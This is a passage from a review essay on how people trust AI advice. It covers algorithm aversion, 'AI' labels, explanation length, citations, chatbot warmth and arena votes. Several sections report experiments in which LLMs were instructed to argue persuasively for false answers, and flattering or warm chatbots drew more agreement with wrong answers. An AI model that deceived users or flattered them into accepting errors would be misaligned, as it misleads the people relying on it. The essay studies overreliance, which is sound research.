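Other researchers have tried to reduce aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion and found a small average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had the largest effect, 0.55. The methods they list as most promising include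 telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

Both of those methods could also make people more willing to use a bad algorithm. Popularity is only a rough guide to accuracy, and describing a task differently doesn't improve the advice. Making people use AI more helps only if they were using it too little, or if the extra reliance is mainly on correct answers.

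### The effect of an "AI" label

Experiments that change only the stated source of advice show most directly that trust can vary while quality stays the same. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,280 people in total saw the same four medical questions and answers. Participants were told that the answers came from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with AI. In fact, ChatGPT had generated all the answers, and a physician had checked and edited them.

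People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI. In the first experiment, the difference in perceived reliability between the physician and AI labels was d = 0.28. In the second, people were also less willing to follow the advice, with an effect of at least 0.31. These effects remained when the label named a physician as well as AI. But the label had no effect on how easy people found the advice to understand.

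In the second experiment, Reis and colleagues also let participants save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% did so in both the physician and the AI groups. Saving a link is a much smaller commitment than following medical advice, so this shows only that the label did not reduce curiosity. Participants were also judging advice to somebody else, which may feel different from deciding about their own symptoms.

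The label can also affect trust in the person who uses AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a physician. The average trust rating was 3.88 when AI was not mentioned and 3.62 when the physician used it for diagnosis. It was almost as low, at 3.66, when the physician used AI only for administration, which has little to do with medical skill. Schilke and Reimann similarly reported in 2025 that people who disclose using AI are trusted less. If disclosure lowers trust equally for good and bad work, making it mandatory could reduce trust without helping anyone tell the two apart.

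The penalty is not universal. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They showed no systematic preference for the human answers. Beliefs about the author can also matter when they are wrong. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians guessed whether an AI or an expert had written psychological advice. Their guesses were about as accurate as chance, but they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Their belief may have raised the ratings, or they may have assumed that advice they liked came from an expert.

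The content of advice can affect its credibility as much as its stated source. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 US adults health advice from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, the advice's credibility averaged 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT, so describing an AI as specialised in health care did not make its advice more credible. The researchers also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. All of it was meant to be accurate, but intuitive advice averaged 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between the human nurse and the AI sources.

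This is closer to the question of surface quality, because a reader can notice whether advice sounds sensible without checking it, just as they can notice fluency. In this experiment, whether advice sounded sensible was unrelated to whether it was right. The gap was larger for chest pain than for diet, but the counterintuitive advice about chest pain was to treat acid reflux instead of going to the emergency room. People who doubted it may have been weighing the danger of a mistake as well as its likelihood.

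### What a preference between sources leaves out

Preferring one source to another does not show whether people trust either the right amount. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' airline study who had seen the model's errors were averse to it but still overestimated it, expecting it to get 15 states exactly right when it would get only six.

In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, some participants received an estimate from one randomly chosen person, and others received one from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, people should generally give one other person's estimate a weight of 0.5, and participants should have given the algorithm's a weight of 1. They gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. They gave more weight to the algorithm than to the person, but fell further short of the weight it deserved.

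Most of these experiments also can't measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose a forecaster before seeing the forecasts that would count, so they could not accept the good ones and reject the bad. Reis and colleagues used only advice that a physician had checked. Suppose that people accept 70% of a human's right answers and 60% of the human's wrong ones, and that an "AI" label raises these figures to 80% and 70%. An experiment that used only right answers would show that the label improved people's decisions. It would not show that people also accepted more wrong answers, by the same amount, and were no better at telling the two apart.

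The apparent benefit of algorithm appreciation has the same problem. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, people who relied more on the algorithm's advice got closer to the truth because the advice was off by only one pound. If the advice had been 210 pounds and they had relied on it just as much, many would have been further from the truth than the people who relied on it less.

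## Experiments that change how an answer looks

Five recent experiments changed the length, tone or citations of LLM answers without changing whether the answers were correct. Three of them also mixed right and wrong answers, so they could measure how well people told the two apart.

### Length and stated confidence

An LLM produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can look up the probability it assigned to the option it chose, which they call the model's confidence. Users usually see the answer and an explanation but not this number, and the explanation may sound just as sure at 45% confidence as at 95%. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge from the explanation alone whether an answer is right.

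The researchers recruited 301 US adults online. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects such as physics and history, while GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers scored the models' confidence and the participants' estimates in the same two ways.

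Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. The researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose someone is 90% confident in half of the answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in the other half, of which 50% are right. Their calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

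AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The calibration gap is people's calibration error minus the model's, and the discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus people's.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
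| Calibration error: model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC: model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC: people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC: people, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

When given ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. People also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy.

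That overconfidence comes partly from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. A participant who correctly expected the model to get 85% of ordinary trivia questions right would have looked overconfident by 22 points. General optimism can't explain the discrimination gap, however, because AUC depends only on how people rank the answers.

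Steyvers and colleagues had the models write each explanation in nine versions, with three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") and three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest version gave only the model's answer and its stated confidence. Participants believed answers more when the wording was more confident, much as people do with human advisers.

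They also believed answers more when the explanations were longer. The results were 25 times as likely if longer explanations raise confidence as they were if length makes no difference. The extra text didn't help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest. Since the answers were the same at every length, the added confidence is close to a pure effect of surface quality.

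The "matched wording" rows in the table show the results when stated confidence followed the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. Both gaps narrowed. The researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence using the same data, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. But for GPT-3.5 the average AUC across all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65, and a further experiment with 81 people and less formulaic wording produced similar improvements. People can evidently use a surface cue well when it is informative.

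In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves. Matched wording helped them judge the model's answers but did not make their own choices more accurate, mostly because they lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look up the correct one or ask an expert.

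### Explanations and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured what people did with an answer. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and responses from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta was right on four questions, but participants didn't know this and got no feedback. Some responses were a single sentence. Others added a paragraph of explanation generated by GPT-4o, three clickable sources, or both.

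The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. People's intuitions about these questions therefore tended to be wrong.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
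| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 51.5% |

Averaged over responses with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement by about 9 points when Theta was right and about 7 points when Theta was wrong. Explanations made people more willing to agree with Theta but did little to help them decide when they should. When there were no sources, participants rated answers with explanations as almost equally well justified whether the answers were right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51).

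In three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, GPT-4o contradicted itself, which gave readers a visible clue to the error. In one, it wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Agreement with wrong answers was 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. Kim and colleagues note that a smaller fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues also found that explanations increase overreliance and that contradictions can reduce it.

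This shows that some people respond to what an explanation says, not only to its presence. The evidence is weaker than the evidence on explanations, because the researchers found the contradictions instead of planting them. All of the contradictions came from three questions, which may have been easier to get right for other reasons. Even with the contradiction on the screen, about 70% of people accepted the wrong answer, not much below the 73% who did so when there was no explanation.

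### Citations, real and random

In the same experiment, sources had a more useful effect than explanations. On average, they raised agreement with right answers by about 4 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8. Reading the sources may not fully explain this effect, since most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on one. Another 45 clicked on a source for all four questions that offered them.

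When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who did not click. The people who chose to click may have differed from those who did not, which could explain part of the gap. The links came from an AI search engine and were real and relevant, so Kim and colleagues' result is evidence for good sources but offers little insight into how people respond to bad ones.

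Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, tested how irrelevant citations affect trust. In their experiment, 303 people each typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in GPT-4's answers from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, participants saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as small numbers in brackets, and the web address showed only when the participant moved the mouse over a number. Some participants got citations to pages that a web search had found for that answer. Others got random citations taken from earlier participants' questions.

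The supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* reports average trust of 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Having any citation raised trust by a small amount, about 0.17 standard deviations, and the difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, which is only about 0.13 points higher than with no citations.

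Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that valid citations increase trust. Their analysis also treats roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the results look more certain than they are.

Much of the lower trust in answers with random citations may come from chance differences between the groups or their questions, rather than from people noticing that the citations were irrelevant. A random citation looked exactly like a valid one until someone pointed at it, and participants did this for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). For so few checks to lower average trust by 0.27 points, each would have had to lower trust in that answer by nearly three points. But trust in answers whose random citations people had checked averaged 7.55, less than a point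 below the average for all cited answers. Finding a random citation also did not reduce trust in later answers.

Checking a random citation removed its benefit, leaving trust no higher than for an answer with no citations. But even 9.8% is a generous estimate of how often people checked, because it includes those who saw the address without opening the page.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 people chosen to resemble the US adult population. Participants read answers from what is now Google's AI Overviews to nine search queries, on subjects from gun control to vaccine schedules. They rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

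Adding references raised the score by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. The sample was large enough to detect these effects clearly, but they are tiny on a seven-point scale. References had a significant effect on trust for only three of the nine queries: jobs that AI replaces, civilian oversight of the police, and policy against inflation. The effect was larger among people without a college degree.

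Participants trusted answers with invalid references about as much as answers with valid ones. The difference was 0.02 points, which could be chance. Li and Aral take this to mean that references create trust even when they are broken or invented. But in seven of the nine answers, the researchers replaced only one reference, so a reader who clicked on one link could easily have missed the bad one. In the other two, Google's original references were already faulty, so the "valid" version also contained errors.

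The same experiment tested a cue unrelated to quality. Li and Aral told some participants that a certain percentage of users had found the AI's information on the topic helpful, but the figure was random. Trust was about 0.2 points lower when the figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%. People may respond more to a made-up approval rating than to references, though the comparison is rough because it sets the effect of adding references against the effect of changing a rating from low to high.

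### Warmth

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested a friendly tone under more realistic conditions, letting people question a GPT-4.1 chatbot, search the web or use other AI tools. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions and saw a suggestion from the chatbot for each one. Half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong. For some participants, the chatbot rewrote its neutral answers with emojis and emotional language, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with an offer to explore the topic further. A browser extension recorded which pages all participants visited.

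When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high if it was warm rather than neutral (p = 0.03, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if warmth had no effect). When the chatbot was right, warmth multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.9, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth encourages overreliance, but the two effects are too similar to show that it makes people especially prone to accept errors. More likely, warmth raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike, as explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

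Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. This is compatible with more agreement on wrong answers, because each question had three wrong options and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.78 out of 7 against 5.66 for the warm one, so the experiment compared a friendly chatbot with a friendlier one. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users trusted an extroverted LLM financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

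Access to the web did not solve the problem, partly because people's decisions to check had little to do with the answer. Neither the chatbot's tone nor its correctness significantly changed whether they visited an ordinary website. Such visits were made by 82 people for all six questions, by 54 for only some, and by 63 for none. Yet in written comments, 115 people said they checked only under certain conditions. Some of them may have checked with other AI tools or found every question doubtful. Still, the mismatch suggests that people who report checking selectively, as many do in surveys, may be describing a habit more than a judgment about each answer.

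People who generally consulted more other AI tools were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more than usual. These people may have been better at finding answers. Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict better accuracy. However, websites disagree on the questions used, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, so a web search was less helpful than it would be for most facts.

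### Signs that people respond to correctness

The warmth experiment also provides good evidence against the claim that trust follows surface quality alone. Across all answers, the odds that participants agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right as when it was wrong. A warm tone multiplied the odds by about 1.6, but this effect could be due to chance. Correctness therefore mattered more than warmth. However, participants had the means to find out whether the chatbot was right, and the researchers excluded those who made no meaningful effort. People who are in a hurry, or who would refuse to install a tracking extension, might do worse.

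Kim and colleagues saw something similar in a preliminary study in which 16 people used ChatGPT freely while thinking aloud. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 cases where its first answer was right, and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but these participants told right from wrong better than the 308 people who each saw one fixed response to a question chosen to mislead them. Those who avoided errors mostly did so by checking sources, and some by asking repeatedly about a single fact.

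When Li and Aral presented identical answers as either AI-generated or traditional search results, people were less willing to share the AI version. They also trusted it slightly less, by 0.04 points, but the significance of that difference depended on the statistical test. Other experiments also found a penalty for an "AI" label. However, Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues in which information seemed more credible in a conversation than as static text. Both findings could be true if the label lowers trust and the conversational format raises it.

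Newer models have superseded all the systems in these experiments, from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 to GPT-4.1. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions from a public collection that LLMs had answered badly, but newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write their own. The appeal of a long or friendly answer probably depends more on readers than on models and may well persist, but the harm it does depends on how often the answers are wrong.

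In Kim and colleagues' study, when Theta was right half the time, people did slightly worse with explanations and sources than with sources alone. If people agreed with right and wrong answers at the rates seen in the study, adding explanations would help overall once Theta was right more than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, people would answer 74% of questions correctly with explanations and sources, compared with 69% with sources alone. They would also accept 77% of its wrong answers instead of 68%.

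## Experiments that change how often the AI is right

If trust follows surface quality, people's reliance on an AI should also barely change with how often it is right. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments by varying how often an LLM argued for the correct answer. People adjusted their reliance to how often it was right, but only when they learned the correct answers along the way.

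### Learning from four answers

In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered two-option questions, then reconsidered five of their answers after discussing each one with GPT-4.5. The conversations lasted just over a minute on average. The researchers allowed GPT-4.5 to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. After reconsidering each answer, participants saw the correct one.

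In the fifth conversation, which was the test, the LLM in every group argued against the participant's original answer and was right about half the time. Any systematic difference between the groups therefore came from its accuracy in the earlier conversations. Participants switched to its answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had never been right.

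Some people would have switched anyway, because they were close to guessing. Jones and colleagues estimated how many from each participant's original confidence, c, on a scale from 0 to 1:

chance of switching = (1 − c) ÷ 2

The probability of switching answers by chance falls from 50% for someone with no idea to zero for someone who is certain. For the test, the researchers picked questions that participants had been very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%, so about 40% of answers would be expected to switch by chance. This baseline is an assumption, since no group answered the question again without advice. If it is roughly right, the LLM still persuaded people after being wrong four times out of four.

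These participants had noticed the LLM's failures. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the LLM that had always been right. Perhaps they still followed the unreliable LLM's advice because they had little other information.

Feedback taught participants how much to trust the LLM overall, but not how to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On the fifth question, they accepted 76% of its right answers and 82% of its wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When the LLM had been right on every earlier question, they accepted 96% of its wrong answers.

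### Removing the feedback

Jones and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The LLM's record now made no difference, but nearly everyone switched, which left little room for a difference to appear. The two experiments also took place at different times.

The third experiment, with 420 students, dealt with both problems. The researchers randomly decided who got feedback, and they tested each participant on the correctly answered question they were most confident about. That confidence averaged 95%. The LLM always argued for the wrong answer, and the chance baseline was about 3%. Some participants had a conversation with the LLM, while others saw a one-line hint that the LLM's answer was correct, with no argument.

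| Experiment | LLM had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: conversation, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: conversation, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: hint, feedback | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: hint, no feedback | 19% | not tested | 16% |

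The percentages are the share of participants who switched to the LLM's answer in the final test. Without feedback, the LLM that had always been wrong persuaded slightly more participants in conversation than the one that had always been right, though this could be chance. A good record could have raised the odds of persuasion by a factor of about 1.6 at most without feedback. With feedback, it raised them by a factor of about 12.

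Feedback can also lead people to accept wrong answers. These participants had good reason to trust an LLM that had been right four times in a row, but when it then gave a wrong answer, 67% of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. A reliable tool can do more damage when it fails because people have learned to trust it.

Presentation also mattered. Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of participants and hints persuaded 17%, although both recommended the same kind of wrong answer. The gap isn't purely an effect of surface quality, because the conversations contained arguments as well as polish, though every argument was for a false conclusion.

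### Trust that starts high

In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who knew nothing about the LLM's record followed it about as often as those in the first experiment who had seen it get everything right. The researchers had expected people to distrust the LLM until it proved itself, but they conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and falls when people see errors. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, similarly found that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

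The fourth experiment suggests that a good record can still make an adviser more persuasive. It used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5 and recruited 386 US adults online, some of whom served as advisers. All decision-makers got feedback, and their adviser had been right either always or half the time. The LLM that had always been right persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 90% in the last, an increase that could be chance. However, it had mostly argued for true answers in the first conversation and did so only half the time in the last. In a fairer comparison, where it argued for true answers half the time in both conversations, persuasion rose from 74% to 90%. That increase was statistically significant, but it became uncertain when the researchers used a broader set of first conversations.

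This experiment also compared the LLM with human advisers, who had the same instructions to defend an assigned answer. Across all conversations, decision-makers ended up agreeing with the LLM 83% of the time and with humans 65% of the time. In the final test, the LLM persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, so a perfect record made them only slightly more persuasive.

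People may have preferred the LLM partly for its surface quality. Its messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it already had a large lead in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record. But the human advisers also made worse arguments. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the LLM. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People who discounted such an adviser despite a track record of correct answers were responding to real flaws in the arguments.

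Flattery is more clearly a surface feature. Across the experiments, an LLM's odds of persuading a participant were about 2.5 times as high when its opening message flattered them. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. GPT-5 flattered much less than GPT-4.5 and was still very persuasive.

### When people notice false claims

People did resist some of the false claims. In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, before the LLM had a track record, it persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. These conversations were about questions whose answers participants had felt sure of. In the third experiment, the gap without feedback was much smaller (65% against 59%) and could have been due to chance.

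Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that this advantage for true claims grew with participants' confidence in their original answers. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance of persuading someone who was right fell from 82% to 60%, while for someone who was wrong it fell only from 83% to 77%. The advantage therefore grew from about 1 percentage point to 17. People who were confident and right seem to have known something that helped them see through a bad argument. Stubbornness doesn't explain the difference well, because it should have made confident people resist persuasion about equally whether they were right or wrong.

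Part of the advantage came from conversations in which the LLM stopped defending the answer it had to argue for. This happened in 8% of conversations where that answer was false, and in only one of 1,467 where it was true. Without these conversations, the overall advantage was slightly too small to be statistically significant, but the link with confidence remained.

Other research also suggests that people rely on AI less when they feel sure of themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes a small analysis of 27 people whose first answers differed from an AI's. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Accuracy can matter more than presentation when users have their own expectations. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019),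 accuracy affected trust more than whether a system's explanations faithfully reflected how it worked. The systems that were right 97% of the time all ranked higher in trust than those that were right 76% of the time, which all ranked higher than those that were right 3% of the time. This is likely because accurate systems contradict users' expectations less often.

This protection has limits. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Without feedback, people who had resisted the LLM's false claims were as easy to persuade in the final test as people who had heard only true ones. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the LLM was unreliable.

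### Judging an adviser without feedback

Earlier researchers found that people could learn how accurate an adviser was without feedback. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2020), Pescetelli and Yeung asked 46 people to judge which of two boxes contained more dots. Four virtual advisers gave their opinions. Two were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. The more accurate advisers had more influence in both groups.

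Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. If someone is sure of an answer and an adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong. When the two make their errors independently, and there are only two possible answers, how often they agree depends on how often each is right:

chance of agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a is the person's accuracy and b is the adviser's. People in the dot experiment were right about 70% of the time on their own, so they would agree with an 80% accurate adviser 62% of the time and with a 60% accurate one 54% of the time. They could notice this difference over the 100 rounds they had with each adviser.

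But if a is 50%, the chance of agreement is 50% no matter how good the adviser is. Jones and colleagues deliberately created this situation. For the first four conversations, they chose two questions that the participant had confidently answered correctly and two that they had confidently answered incorrectly. The LLM agreed with the participant on two of the four, so participants couldn't learn anything from how often it agreed with them. They also had only four conversations to learn from, and no other adviser to compare it with.

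The type of question also affects how easily people can spot bad advice. Jones and colleagues explain that Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants estimated the dates of historical events and saw an adviser's estimate with a range around it. A very wide range suggests that the adviser is unsure, and someone who dates the US constitution to 1450 clearly knows little about it. When there are only two options, a bad answer looks much like a good one, and an LLM can make the bad answer look better with a fluent explanation.

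So the studies don't really contradict each other. People can judge an adviser without feedback if they know enough about the subject, or if the errors are visible. Chatbot users are sometimes in this position, for example when they ask about their own profession, but they often ask because they don't know the answer.

Agreement can also mislead. In another experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung independently varied how often advisers agreed with participants and how often they were right. Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed more often as more competent, but did not consistently rate the more accurate ones higher. Accuracy still slightly affected how much the advice influenced them. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that when people have no information about a model's performance, their reliance on it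 depends on how often it agrees with them on questions they feel confident about. Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy if people and the AI make the same mistakes, which seems likely for popular misconceptions that are common in the text LLMs learn from.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Feedback doesn't have to come after every answer. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) had people predict whether 40 speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each time, participants made a prediction, saw a machine learning model's prediction and could then change their own. In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, some read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same model predictions.

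At first, people relied more on the model when its stated accuracy was high. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to its prediction. Halfway through, a single screen showed them their own score and that the model had got 80% of its predictions right. After that, stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4% of the variation.

In another experiment, 1,042 people saw a model get 55%, 80% or 100% of its first 20 predictions right. Its last 20 predictions were the same for everyone. The better the model had done on the first 20, the more people relied on it for the last 20, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. This is strong evidence that people respond to reliability when they can see it, even if they see only one summary of it.

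Participants may partly have been comparing the model with themselves. In the first experiment, even people who had read that the model was 95% accurate relied on it somewhat more after learning that it had scored 80%. Nearly all participants had scored lower. But Yin and colleagues found that people whose model had a stated accuracy of 90% and scored only 55% did not rely on it more, even if they had scored lower themselves.

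Seeing an accuracy figure can also increase people's trust, whatever the figure is. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants trying to detect deception trusted a machine's predictions more when they were shown its accuracy, even if it was only 50%. Explaining the 50% as a frequency almost eliminated this effect.

Seeing an AI's errors doesn't always make people's trust in it more accurate. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Ragan, 2026) found that people who corrected a system on questions with objective answers came to trust it less and to think it less accurate, even when it had improved in response. Correcting the system may have drawn their attention to its mistakes, and watching an algorithm err also put people off in the experiments on algorithm aversion.

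### From persuasive liars to ordinary assistants

Jones and colleagues offered no payment for correct answers, so their participants may not have tried very hard. A small reward might not have changed much, since Yin and colleagues found that paying people 10 cents per correct prediction had no significant effect on their reliance, but a larger one could have. The participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates at one US university, and the questions were mostly reasoning puzzles chosen because people found them hard. The fourth experiment used a broader sample but gave everyone feedback, so it is uncertain whether other adults would also fail to adjust without feedback.

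The LLM's instructions are a bigger difference from everyday use. An ordinary assistant isn't usually told to defend a false answer, and it may admit a mistake when a user objects. Participants were also not allowed to look anything up. The 48% figure for people who gave up a correct belief after talking to an LLM that had always been wrong is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots mislead people in daily life.

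However, honest mistakes could be more persuasive than lies. In the final test of the fourth experiment, human advisers defending a false answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally given that answer themselves, and 26% if they had not. It is unclear whether the same is true of LLMs. Participants also struggled to tell mistakes from lies. When the LLM had misled them in the first experiment, they thought it about equally likely that it had made errors and that someone had instructed it to argue for the wrong answer.

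Everyday users would also need much more feedback to learn how reliable a tool is. Four answers are enough to tell apart an LLM that is always right and one that is always wrong, but real tools differ less. If answers are independent, a tool that is right 95% of the time has an 81% chance of getting four in a row right, and one that is right 80% of the time has a 41% chance, so a user who checks all four answers could still easily mistake the weaker tool for the better one.

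## What chatbot users vote for, and what training on their votes does

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and knew the answers. Websites called arenas record what people prefer when they ask their own questions. A user types a question, two LLMs answer it side by side, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena's *FAQ*, from the company behind the best-known of these sites, explains that users see the models' names only after voting, so a maker's reputation has little chance to sway the official rankings. But a vote doesn't show whether the winning answer was right.

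### How to find out what wins votes

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes on LLMs that search the web and cite what they find. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, 11,650 users in 136 countries had about 24,000 conversations and cast more than 12,000 votes.

Arenas turn votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each LLM a strength score and predicts each contest from the difference between the two scores. Researchers can add a feature of the answers, such as length:

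chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d)

d = (strength of A − strength of B) + coefficient × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

The same pairs of LLMs answer many questions, and which of the two gives the longer answer varies. If longer answers win more often than the strength scores predict, the coefficient for length is positive. Researchers rescale the differences to compare features measured in different units. With a coefficient of 0.29, a lead of one rescaled unit multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.29, or about 1.34, which raises a 50% chance of winning to about 57%.

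This method separates a feature's effect only from the effects of the other variables in the equation. An answer with more citations may also cover more of the topic, and if the equation leaves out coverage, the citation coefficient will include some of the effect of coverage.

### Citations that don't support the claim

For about 780 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had an LLM compare each cited web page with the claim it was attached to. Votes rose almost as much with irrelevant citations as with supporting ones. The table compares their coefficients with those from SciArena, a similar arena for scientists.

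| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

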